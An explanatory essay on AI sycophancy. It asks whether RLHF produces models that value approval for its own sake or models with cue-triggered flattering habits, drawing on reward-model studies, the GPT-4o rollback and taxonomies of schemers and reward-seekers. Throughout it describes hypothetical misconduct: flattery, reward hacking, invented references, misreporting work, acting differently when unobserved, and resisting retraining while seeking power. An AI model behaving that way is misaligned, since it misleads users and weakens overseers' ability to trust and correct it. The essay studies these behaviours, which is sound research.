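# Terminal Approval-Seeking and Sycophancy as a Learned Habit in AI Models

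## How training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy in AI is behaviour in which a model agrees with, praises or validates someone more than the truth or that person's interests justify. The models are mostly large language models, which learn to produce text by predicting what comes next. Companies then train them further to serve as assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude. A sycophantic assistant may call a mediocre poem moving, or drop a correct answer as soon as the user doubts it. Much of the further training relies on someone's judgments of the model's answers, and people often enjoy agreement, so researchers have long suspected that training on these judgments teaches models to flatter.

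It is less clear what such training teaches the model. The same process may have led the model to value approval for its own sake, or it may have produced a collection of habits, each triggered by particular cues.

### From rankings to reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI started from GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text from the internet, and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. Then, for each prompt, they ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons, and this stage used about 33,000 prompts.

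People are too slow to judge every answer a model writes in training. OpenAI therefore trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' verdicts. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r. Training adjusts these numbers until the gap between two answers matches the odds that a rater prefers one to the other:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

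Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%. The formula has no term for truth or usefulness, so the reward model learns them only as far as the raters' choices reflect them. Those choices were also noisy. Two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of raters they had not been trained on about 70% of the time.

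In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting point, because a model optimized too hard for the score ends up exploiting the reward model's errors. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model, which was trained this way, to GPT-3's 85% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, so training on approval can make a model more truthful. One detail points the other way, though, because Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first in training and asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only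 in the final evaluation.

A slight lean among raters can grow into a marked tendency in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how. In an idealised version of the last stage, training multiplies the old probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(β·r(y))

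Here β measures how strongly training favors higher-scoring answers. In an invented example, an assistant agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers before this stage, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer one point higher than every correcting one. With β = 1, the share of agreeing answers rises to 40%, and with β = 2, to 65%. If correcting answers score higher, the same training lowers that share. If the model never agreed with the false belief before this stage, training has no agreeing answers to amplify.

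Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favor flattery. They took factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, which creates an incentive to flatter on a minority of them. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from a larger pool produced more agreement on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less on the rest.

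### Automatically checked tasks

Some reinforcement learning doesn't depend on anyone's approval. If a maths problem has a known answer, or a program must pass a set of tests, a short script can assign the reward. Such a script "can't be flattered", as *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it, but it can still be wrong. Passing the public tests is necessary but not sufficient for a program to be correct, a point that *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) builds on, so a model can earn full marks with code that fails elsewhere. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and this doesn't require flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the field, treats automatic checks and human raters as complementary, since the checks leave out tone,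 style and general helpfulness.

An AI judge with a written rubric is a middle option between a script and a human rater. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a scheme in which the judge decides yes or no on each criterion, each criterion has a positive or negative weight, and the reward is the weighted total divided by the best possible score. The criteria themselves can reward flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

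The team then trained a small Llama model in separate runs, using 20 rubrics that each favoured one such value and 20 that each favoured its opposite. In every pair, the rubric favouring the value produced more unwarranted agreement, but the average difference was small (39.9% against 36.9%). The researchers had also picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to show the effect.

### A behaviour, whatever its cause

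In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters to gain something, and some definitions of AI sycophancy include such a motive. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a model that "single-mindedly pursue[s] human approval". *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers test for sycophancy and finds nothing that would establish a motive. Researchers check, for instance, whether an answer changes when the user claims a certain background or asks "Are you sure?". Batzner and colleagues prefer to call such results "agreeableness bias" unless someone has measured how people perceive the answers.

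The word "sycophancy" is too well established to drop, but its definition must leave out the motive. Otherwise, anyone who shows that a model flatters has also shown, by definition, that it wants approval. The behavioural definition still needs a standard for "beyond what the truth supports". Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a strict one, counting only a failure to challenge a claim that calls for correction, so agreeing with a user who is right does not qualify. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to personal advice, where often no fact settles the matter, by counting excessive protection of the user's self-image. In one of their examples, a person left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up, while the human reply said that the person was in the wrong.

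### What raters preferred in 2023

The classic evidence that human judgments contribute to sycophancy comes from models that are now outdated. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants of the time and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user questioned its answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

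The researchers then took 15,000 pairs of answers from human comparisons that Anthropic had used in training. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as whether one answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the raters preferred. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was one of the best predictors. No single feature changed the probability of an answer being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and the raters also favoured truthful answers.

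A more direct test used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, Sharma and colleagues prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the mistake. The reward model behind Claude 2 preferred the agreeing answer to the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred the explained correction to the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not users who held the mistaken beliefs, so their errors more likely came from being persuaded than from vanity. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive, since each was the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts.

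Claude 2 gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often over the course of reinforcement learning. Yet when the researchers used the reward model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated mistakes less often. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

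Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the same Anthropic collection three years later, along with two others. In Anthropic's data the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between rival models, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which drew annotators from five countries. Much of the preference for agreeable answers came from cases in which the user was right. On invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavoured it.

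This weakens the explanation that raters simply like being flattered. But a model could still learn a general link between agreement and reward from ratings that reward agreement because the user is right, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest. They examined the ratings but did not train a model on them, so this remains a conjecture.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short notice from the same week, conceded that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

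OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company called this an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal. Ryan Lowe, a team lead on InstructGPT who had since left OpenAI, argued in a comment that appears in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* that using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

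The new version did more than pay compliments. By OpenAI's description it validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The model generally did well on OpenAI's usual fixed test sets, which cover areas such as maths, coding and personality. A trial with a small share of users also went well, but OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up rates and side-by-side preferences. A model that has learned to collect thumbs-up should do well on that measure whether or not its answers help anyone, so the trial was a poor test for this fault. Some expert testers did report that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

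Staff watched early use over the weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to soften the effect. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### A desire or a set of responses

OpenAI's explanation stops at the reward signals. It leaves open what the new signal strengthened inside GPT-4o, and there are two main candidates.

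One possible result of training on approval is terminal approval-seeking, in which the model chooses the answer it predicts will win approval and pursues approval as an end in itself. ChatGPT would then flatter its users only because flattery won their approval.

Flattery can also be a learned habit. In this case, training strengthened responses that had earned thumbs-up, such as warm praise for a draft the user seems proud of. Cues in the message now trigger those responses, whether or not they will win approval this time.

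The difference matters because people rely on the same model for other work. Someone who has seen an assistant overpraise a business plan must decide how far to believe it when it reports that its code passes the tests, or that a contract contains no surprises. If the model seeks approval as an end in itself, those reports are suspect too, because whoever reads them is also an evaluator, and they are most suspect where the reader cannot check them. If the praise is a habit, a dry technical report may contain few of the cues that trigger it. The earlier overpraise is then a weaker reason to doubt the report, unless the cues turn out to be very broad.

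## What it means to value approval for its own sake

The idea of a model that wants approval for its own sake predates ChatGPT. In a 2021 guest post on the blog Cold Takes, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra compared training a powerful model to an eight-year-old hiring an adult to run a $1 trillion company the child has inherited. The child has no references and must choose based on interviews and work trials. Some applicants are "Saints", who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Others are "Sycophants", who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. The rest are "Schemers", who want the company's money and power for their own purposes and will be agreeable until they get them.

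Cotra argued that people who train models are much like a child choosing among job candidates who all interview well. The child has little besides the interview to judge by, and trainers reward what a model does while knowing little about why it does it. She defines a Sycophant model as one that would "very literally and single-mindedly pursue human approval". One of her examples is a financial adviser that wins approval when its clients seem to make a lot of money, so it learns to put their money into Ponzi schemes.

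Cotra's label refers to a motive, unlike the term "sycophancy," so the financial adviser can fit it without flattering anyone. But she defined that motive somewhat loosely. In another of her examples, a journalism model fabricates outrageous stories because its evaluators approve of articles that many people read. It's hard to say whether that model's goal is the evaluators' approval or a large readership.

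### Working for the review

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) makes more precise distinctions. It starts from the "reward process", in which a model's behaviour is recorded, judged and scored, and the model is changed as a result. A "training-gamer" understands this process and deliberately tries to do well on some part of it.

A terminal training-gamer values doing well in training for its own sake, like an engineer who simply loves good performance reviews. An instrumental training-gamer wants to do well as a means to something else, like an engineer who wants good reviews in order to get a raise. Carlsmith calls an instrumental training-gamer a schemer if it is seeking power for itself or for other AIs. His taxonomy also includes models that earn high reward without aiming at the reward process.

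| Carlsmith's category | What the model aims at | An engineer like this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training saint | What the process is meant to reward, such as helpful answers | Wants to build the widget the company asked for |
| Misgeneralized non-training-gamer | Something else that happened to earn reward, such as a warm tone | Wants to build a slightly different widget that reviewers also like |
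| Terminal training-gamer | A good result from the reward process, for its own sake | Wants good reviews |
| Instrumental training-gamer | A good result from the reward process, as a means | Wants good reviews in order to get a raise |

If a model values a warm tone for its own sake, its terminal goal is warmth, not approval. It would stay warm even to a judge who hated warmth. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* includes "saying sycophantic things to the user" among the proxies that a model might pursue terminally in this way.

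If human approval is both the training signal and what training is meant to reward, a model that wants approval has learned exactly the intended goal and counts as a training saint. Carlsmith discussed this with Evan Hubinger, another researcher of deceptive AI, who thinks the most plausible kind of sycophant is a model aimed at its own concept of human approval. Carlsmith prefers to treat what the raters approve of, such as helpfulness and honesty, as the intended goal, and their approval as part of how that goal is measured. He admits that the line between the two is blurry. Under either description, the model would choose approval over giving a good answer when it couldn't have both.

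Terminal approval-seeking overlaps with terminal training-gaming, but the two differ. A training-gamer might care only about a number in a database and not about what anyone thinks of its work, while an approval-seeker might want a user's thanks in a conversation that nobody will use for training. An approval-seeker also needs to know less about its own situation. Carlsmith's training-gamers understand how their trainers train them, though he allows that a model could value something close to reward while badly misunderstanding its circumstances, such as believing it is a giraffe.

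Training a model on reward doesn't automatically make it value approval for its own sake. Carlsmith accepts the point, made by Alex Turner and others, that reinforcement learning strengthens rewarded actions without necessarily producing a model that wants reward.

### How long an episode lasts

Carlsmith's terminal training-gamer wants reward within one episode. Carlsmith uses "episode" to mean the period over which training pressures a model to care about the consequences of its actions. Training doesn't penalize the model for ignoring anything that happens later. For example, a training run that lasts from January to July can't penalize a model for what its answers cause the following year, so its episodes can last at most six months. People often use the word differently, for a convenient unit such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user.

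The unit that is most convenient to treat as an episode can be the wrong one. Carlsmith describes a game in which an agent chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. If a day is really an episode, training should teach the agent to take the point. In experiments of this kind that Krueger and colleagues ran in 2020, agents trained with policy gradients, a basic algorithm, did learn to take it. But some agents trained with Q-learning, another standard algorithm, gave the points away almost 90% of the time, even though the designers had set that algorithm to ignore later days. A developer who treats each conversation as a separate episode could be making the same mistake.

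Wanting approval over the long run is a different goal from wanting approval of the current reply, and it can lead to the opposite behaviour. Suppose a user asks whether her novel is ready to send to publishers, and it isn't. A model that wants her to approve of this reply has a reason to say yes, but one that wants the most approval over the next ten years might tell her the truth, so that she comes back with a better draft and a higher opinion of its advice.

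That second model would also have reasons to keep retraining from changing its goals and to seek power, which would let it secure more approval later. If it games its training to gain that power, Carlsmith counts it as a schemer, even though its only final goal is reward.

### Four criteria

A usable definition has to exclude both the habitual flatterer and the schemer. A model seeks approval for its own sake if it meets four conditions:

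1. It represents an evaluator.
2. Its beliefs about that evaluator guide its actions.
3. It changes its means when the old means stop winning approval.
4. No further goal explains why it pursues approval.

A model represents an evaluator if it has some internal stand-in for whoever or whatever will judge its output. This condition is easy to meet, because a language model trained on millions of reviews and marked essays can describe what a teacher or a customer would like without valuing their approval. The condition still excludes a model that praises a draft only because the message contains phrases like "I'm so proud of this", without predicting how anyone will judge its response.

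An action can win approval without being guided by beliefs about what wins approval. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point with an example from the philosophy of intention. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car from nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was. A model's compliment can please a user by accident in the same way. The natural test of whether the model is seeking approval is to change only what it believes about the evaluator. A model that wants the approval of the person grading its feedback should cut the praise if it learns that this person dislikes it.

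The ability to change means matters because a habit and a goal can produce the same behaviour as long as the habit works. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. If raters grew suspicious of compliments and began rewarding answers that look rigorous, an approval-seeker that learned of this would drop the compliments and add references, possibly invented ones, while a habitual flatterer would keep giving compliments. More training could eventually change the habit too, so the switch is evidence of a goal only if the model makes it because of what it has learned about the raters, without further training.

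Approval-seeking is terminal when no further goal explains it. In the simplest definition from Ward and colleagues, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make that action just as good as the one it chose. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they will grow, and if they were certain to grow anyway, she would stop. Similarly, a model that flatters for approval should lose its reason to flatter once approval is certain whatever it writes. Strictly, it would then be indifferent to flattering, so an experimenter would also have to attach a small penalty to flattery before expecting it to stop.

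This shows only that approval is one of the model's aims. Ward and colleagues designed their definition to include means as well as ends. A robot whose job is to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off first, because it would skip any of these steps that was going to happen anyway. To find out whether approval is a means or an end, the experimenter has to guarantee the goal that approval might serve. For example, if a model seems to want approval so that the company will release it, the experimenter can make release certain and see whether the model still seeks approval. If it stops, it was using approval as a means. If it continues, it may want approval for itself, or it may have some further goal that the experimenter didn't guarantee. The experimenter can rule out these other goals only one at a time, which is a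 serious difficulty for anyone who tries this on a real model.

### Whose approval, and when

A model that meets all four conditions could still want several different things that might be called approval. Carlsmith's distinctions between kinds of reward show how much these things can differ, though he calls the distinctions hazy.

A model might care about the rating it will actually receive, or about the rating it would receive if someone checked. Suppose users rate one reply in a hundred. A model that wants actual thumbs-up has a reason to ask for ratings, and perhaps to ask only the users who seem happy. If it instead wants each reply to be one that a rater would like, it has no reason to ask, and it will put the same effort into the 99 replies that go unrated. Carlsmith suspects that training would often discourage models from wanting actual ratings, if pursuing them sometimes reduced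 the model's reward.

The judging process can also change. Suppose a company replaces raters who enjoyed compliments with raters who mark them down. A model that wants approval from the current process will adapt by giving fewer compliments. But a model could instead have learned to want approval by the old raters' standards, and it would keep giving them. This looks much like a habit, but new information about the old raters would still change the model's behavior. If it learned that they had always hated exclamation marks, it would stop using them. Carlsmith considers a goal fixed on an old process less likely than one that follows the current process, because further training under the new raters would push against the old goal.

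A model could also care about what a hypothetical set of evaluators would think of its answer. If the judge is real, the model has a fairly clear incentive to mislead the judge or tamper with the record of the verdict. Carlsmith finds it less clear what a model would do if it cared about a hypothetical verdict. Much would depend on what the imagined judge is like. Terminal approval-seeking is worrying when the judge can be wrong. But a judge who knew every relevant fact and had no vanity would be hard to win over with flattery, so a model that wanted this judge's approval would behave a lot like one that wanted to be right.

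Models can also differ in which part of the reward process they value. A model controlling a coffee-making robot might value sensor readings that show good coffee, a high score from the reward model, or a particular number in storage. These nearly always occur together in ordinary training, so training gives little reason to expect a model to value one over another. Only a model that values a high score from the reward model values approval in the usual sense, and it might still prefer a broken reward model that gives everything a high score.

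### Wanting reinforcement, or wanting the job

In *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an essay on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Mallen argues that reward within an episode is only one of several goals that training might produce for much the same reasons. An action earns reward, the reward determines how strongly training reinforces the action, and the reinforced tendencies shape the model that the company deploys. A model could have success at any of these stages as a terminal goal. Mallen calls such models fitness-seekers, by analogy with biological fitness, because they aim at whatever helps their own tendencies survive selection. He considers them plausible because one simple goal of this kind covers every training task, and because a model can act on it without working out how reward serves a long-term plan.

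One variety wants a high return on its current action. In reinforcement learning, the return at step t is the sum of the rewards from that step onward, with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, every action has the same return, and the model behaves exactly like one that wants reward for the episode. The two models can behave differently when trainers judge steps separately. Mallen points to a method called MONA, which adds an approval score to each action. For example, a coding assistant might receive one such score for its plan and later a reward for working code. While planning, a model that cares only about the current action might write the plan that reviewers like best, even if that makes the code harder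 to get right.

Mallen defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, so one conversation can contain several episodes. If trainers reward a model separately for confessing its mistakes, the confession is a new episode. A model that wants reward on the current episode has no reason to protect its earlier answer while confessing. Someone who thought the model wanted approval for "itself" would expect it to protect that answer.

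Another variety wants to be the model that gets deployed, and will give up reward to get there. Such a model would have learned from OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update that flattery can get a model withdrawn. A model that wanted thumbs-up for their own sake might have flattered users again. Mallen expects a similar contrast in what he calls honest tests, in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own reward inside a sealed environment. In theory, a model that wants reward on the episode accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then hesitate to deploy it, while a model that wants deployment refuses. In practice, a model may not believe that the test is honest.

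Only some members of this family want approval for its own sake. A model that wants to be deployed cares about favourable verdicts because they help it get chosen. The type closest to Cotra's Sycophant may be one that Mallen mentions only in an appendix, a model that above all wants things to look good to its developer, so that the developer never notices anything to fix. Because the developer is its evaluator, it might flatter users only as far as it expected the developer not to mind.

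### Hard cases

A model that wants to help may treat approval as evidence that it has helped, much as a teacher takes nodding faces as a sign that the explanation is working. The model represents an evaluator, acts on beliefs about that evaluator and changes course when the feedback turns bad, but it does all of this because it wants to help. If approval were certain whatever the model wrote, it would lose a source of information but still have every reason to write a good answer. If it learned that users who get praise later do worse, it should praise them less even if they enjoy the praise.

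Mallen describes a related model that is harder to classify. It sees itself as a helpful assistant that follows instructions as the user meant them, but training has distorted its idea of what users want into whatever will earn reward. It behaves mostly like a reward-seeker, but it isn't a terminal approval-seeker because its further goal is to do what users want. Mallen thinks it might behave better if someone convinced it that the user didn't want the rewarded behaviour. The classification depends on that possibility, because if no evidence could change the model's view of what users want, little would distinguish it from a model that wants reward for its own sake.

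A model can also reason about its grader and then ignore the conclusion. Suppose it notices that a test script checks only two inputs, and then writes a program that works for all of them. It represents an evaluator, but its beliefs about the evaluator don't guide its action. Ward and colleagues would probably compare it to their example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Bob foresees the loss of the car without intending it. Similarly, a model can correctly predict that its answer will please the grader but give the answer for some other reason. Reasoning about a grader is therefore weaker evidence of approval-seeking than it seems. The absence of such reasoning is also little evidence against it, because, as Mallen notes, most of the reasoning behind reward-seeking could be stored from earlier training, so that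 a model needn't work it out again for each action.

Some models might want approval only in certain contexts, for instance on programming tasks with visible tests but not in conversation. Ward and colleagues allow for such context-dependent intentions, as in their example of a spy who intends to send enemy submarines east only when the minefield lies to the east. A model could likewise count as an approval-seeker on programming tasks if it tracked the tests and changed tactics as they changed. Saying that a model wants approval becomes less informative as the context shrinks. If the only sign of this want is that the model praises a poem whenever a message mentions one, it adds nothing to a description of the habit.

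A model that values approval for its own sake may stop trying to please when it thinks nobody is evaluating it, since there is then no approval to win. Mallen distinguishes reward-seekers that always act as if they might be in training, however strong the evidence against it, from those that care less about reward as they become more confident that they are not in training. Once a model of the second kind believes nobody will modify it, other motives take over, and these could be better or worse than a wish to please.

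Most real models, if they have motives at all, probably have several. A simple invented calculation shows why that makes approval-seeking hard to spot. Suppose a model scores each possible reply like this, with w as the weight it gives to approval:

score = w × (chance of approval) + (1 − w) × (usefulness)

Suppose a flattering reply has a 90% chance of approval and a usefulness of 0.3, while a candid reply has a 60% chance of approval and a usefulness of 0.8. If a model gives weight w to approval and 1 − w to usefulness, it flatters only when w is above 0.625. With equal weights, it chooses the candid reply, which scores 0.70 against 0.60. But if a touchier user has only a 20% chance of approving of the candid reply, that reply scores 0.50 and the same model flatters. So a candid answer to a user who is likely to approve of it doesn't show that the model places no terminal value on approval.

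Mixed motives also complicate the test of guaranteeing approval. Ward and colleagues give the example of a woman who donates to charity because she wants to help, wants to look good to her friends and likes the tax deduction. No single benefit would be enough to make her give. If her friends were going to admire her anyway, she might still give for the other two reasons, and an observer might wrongly conclude that she didn't care about her friends' opinion. Their fuller definition therefore looks for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would remove her reason to act. Similarly, a model that flatters partly for approval and partly because it thinks encouragement helps people might keep flattering after an experimenter guarantees approval alone.

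For models with mixed motives, Carlsmith recommends asking whether a dangerous motive is strong enough to produce the dangerous behaviour, rather than whether there is any trace of it. For approval, the practical question is whether a model cares about it enough to misreport its work when the truth is unwelcome.

### Whether these categories are too human

Many researchers distrust talk of AI models valuing things. Cotra reports that optimists about AI often expect advanced models to act largely out of habit or to work more like tools, and find her Saint, Sycophant and Schemer too anthropomorphic. Ward and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan's similar warning against describing AI systems with words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends". Nothing in the evidence requires a chatbot to feel needy or to enjoy being thanked, though such words make that easy to imagine.

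The usual reply is that the definition doesn't require feelings either. A model could meet all four conditions without having any. "Wanting approval" can refer to a pattern in how the model behaves when it forms new beliefs about the evaluator, when its old methods fail, and when it gets approval without doing anything to earn it. Ward and colleagues offer their behavioural definition of intention for this purpose. Mallen similarly requires only that a model behave as though it wants return.

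This deals with feelings better than with coherence. Ward and colleagues show that their behavioural definition matches one based on the agent's own beliefs and goals only if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning roughly that it responds in the best way to every relevant change. Language models fall well short of that. A model might keep flattering a grader who dislikes flattery because it doesn't value the grader's approval, or because it does but failed to infer that it should stop.

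Carlsmith assumes that the models he discusses make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. He says this assumption isn't innocuous and thinks their pursuit of goals will quite likely be messy. His taxonomy sorts the goals such models might have, so it isn't evidence that today's assistants have goals. In a later piece for Redwood Research, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen calls the misalignment of current models "still somewhat incoherent", though he thinks it increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. If a model's responses to changes in its evaluator follow no stable pattern, "it wants approval" describes the model poorly, even if the model flatters people often.

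## What it means for sycophancy to be a set of learned habits

If flattery is a learned habit, a model can flatter people without wanting anything from them. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner makes the best-known argument for expecting reinforcement learning to work this way.

### What reward strengthens

Turner's argument starts from what reward does during training. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms he has in mind, each update to the model's weights follows this rule:

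change in weights ∝ reward × ∇ log P(answer | prompt)

The last term is the direction in which the weights must move to make the answer more likely. Reward enters the rule only by setting the size of the step in that direction, and a higher reward means a bigger step. The model doesn't receive the reward as an input and doesn't need to represent it.

The next premise is that a training step strengthens the computations active at the time. Turner imagines an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever the AI puts rubbish in a bin. Its network is presumably processing the rubbish and the bin at that point, so the update strengthens routines such as grabbing whatever looks like rubbish near the centre of its view. The AI has no thoughts about the button for the update to strengthen. If it later learns what the button does, it could press the button itself, but its training has given it no motive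 to do so. Turner even expects a clever AI to avoid the button, because pressing it would train the AI to care about the button and leave the rubbish on the floor.

He concludes that agents trained this way probably won't value reward "intrinsically and primarily", though he expects them to have some weaker values around it. He counts an agent as a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one. A coding model that writes the expected outputs into its program to pass a test has exploited the scoring, but that alone doesn't show that it would make this choice.

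One objection is that training selects for models that earn high reward, so it should produce models that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training selects just as strongly for agents that go to red things.

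Turner has narrowed the argument since he published it. In November 2022 he withdrew the general claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, and replaced it with the weaker claim that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In 2023 he added that the argument applies to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which push the model directly towards rewarded actions. These methods include PPO, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, so the restriction matters little here.

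A bigger gap is that Turner did not analyse what happens when trainers start from a language model. The AI in the rubbish example begins with no concept of reward, while a language model has already been trained on text about raters, examiners and customer reviews before reinforcement learning starts. If it sometimes writes an answer because a rater would like it, reward can strengthen that way of choosing answers too.

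Turner's argument is also weaker against the idea that models want approval than against the idea that they want reward. He expects agents to end up pursuing something that accompanied reward in training, such as a clean floor. In RLHF, pleasing the reader accompanied reward, so a model could be indifferent to the reward number, as he predicts, and still have learned to want people to like its answers.

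There is also an argument that training favours goals close to reward, because trainers can find and penalize the others. Suppose a model has learned to value a warm tone for its own sake. Trainers who notice can add tasks where warmth is out of place, such as bug reports, and give warm responses a lower reward. This weakens the goal of being warm but not the goal of getting reward, since a model with that goal drops the warm tone as soon as it stops earning reward. After many rounds of this, the remaining goals should be hard to distinguish from reward.

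The effect of penalties for sycophancy depends on which cases the trainers find. The penalties might only refine a habit, so that the model learns to be warm except in bug reports. With enough exceptions, a single goal may become simpler for the network to learn than a long list of habits, but nobody has shown how many exceptions that would take in a large language model.

A model can also pursue reward purely as a means, like the instrumental training-gamers Carlsmith describes, so the habit hypothesis has to claim more than Turner does. It has to claim that the model flatters without any calculation about approval, whether as an end or as a means.

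### Trigger, response and range

A habit has a trigger, a response and a range. The trigger is the part of the input that sets off the habit, and it can be as simple as a phrase or as abstract as the impression that someone is upset. The response can be one word or a whole style of answering. The range is the set of situations in which the trigger still works. For example, a model might open with a compliment (the response) when a user shares their own writing (the trigger), and do so for poems and essays but not for legal contracts (the range).

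Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, studied a trigger of this kind. They gave seven small language models multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects, each with a remark endorsing a wrong answer, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the endorsed answer 63.7% of the time on average, with rates for individual models from 46.6% to 95.1%.

These figures overstate how often agreement replaced a correct answer, because they include questions the models would have got wrong anyway. Two of the models, OPT and Pythia, were not trained with RLHF, so raters' approval can't explain why they agreed. A model that has only learned to continue text may choose B because the text has just mentioned B.

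The researchers then varied who held the opinion. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 points in any model. Grammatical person mattered more, as "I believe" produced more agreement than "they believe" in all seven models, by 13.6% on average.

A model that wanted approval might show the same pattern, since a beginner may enjoy agreement as much as a professor does, and a third party outside the conversation can't thank the model for it. But a habit triggered by "I believe" would produce the same results. The experiment provides a lot of evidence about the trigger but very little about whether the model expects to gain anything by agreeing.

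Wang and colleagues also looked inside two of the models. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers called activations. A technique called the logit lens converts the activations at an intermediate layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. In Llama 3.1 8B, neither the right answer nor the user's answer was clearly ahead in the first ten layers. The right answer pulled ahead from about layer 16 when the prompt contained no opinion, but when the user gave an opinion, the user's answer pulled ahead instead and had a clear lead by about layer 19.

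The paper describes this as an override of learned knowledge, but its data suggest a slightly different account, because the model never developed a strong preference for the right answer when the prompt contained an opinion. The researchers also swapped activations between runs at layer 32. Activations from a run without an opinion cut Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. Since this model has only 32 layers, the swap came just before the answer. It shows that the late activations carry the agreement, but it provides little evidence about what caused it.

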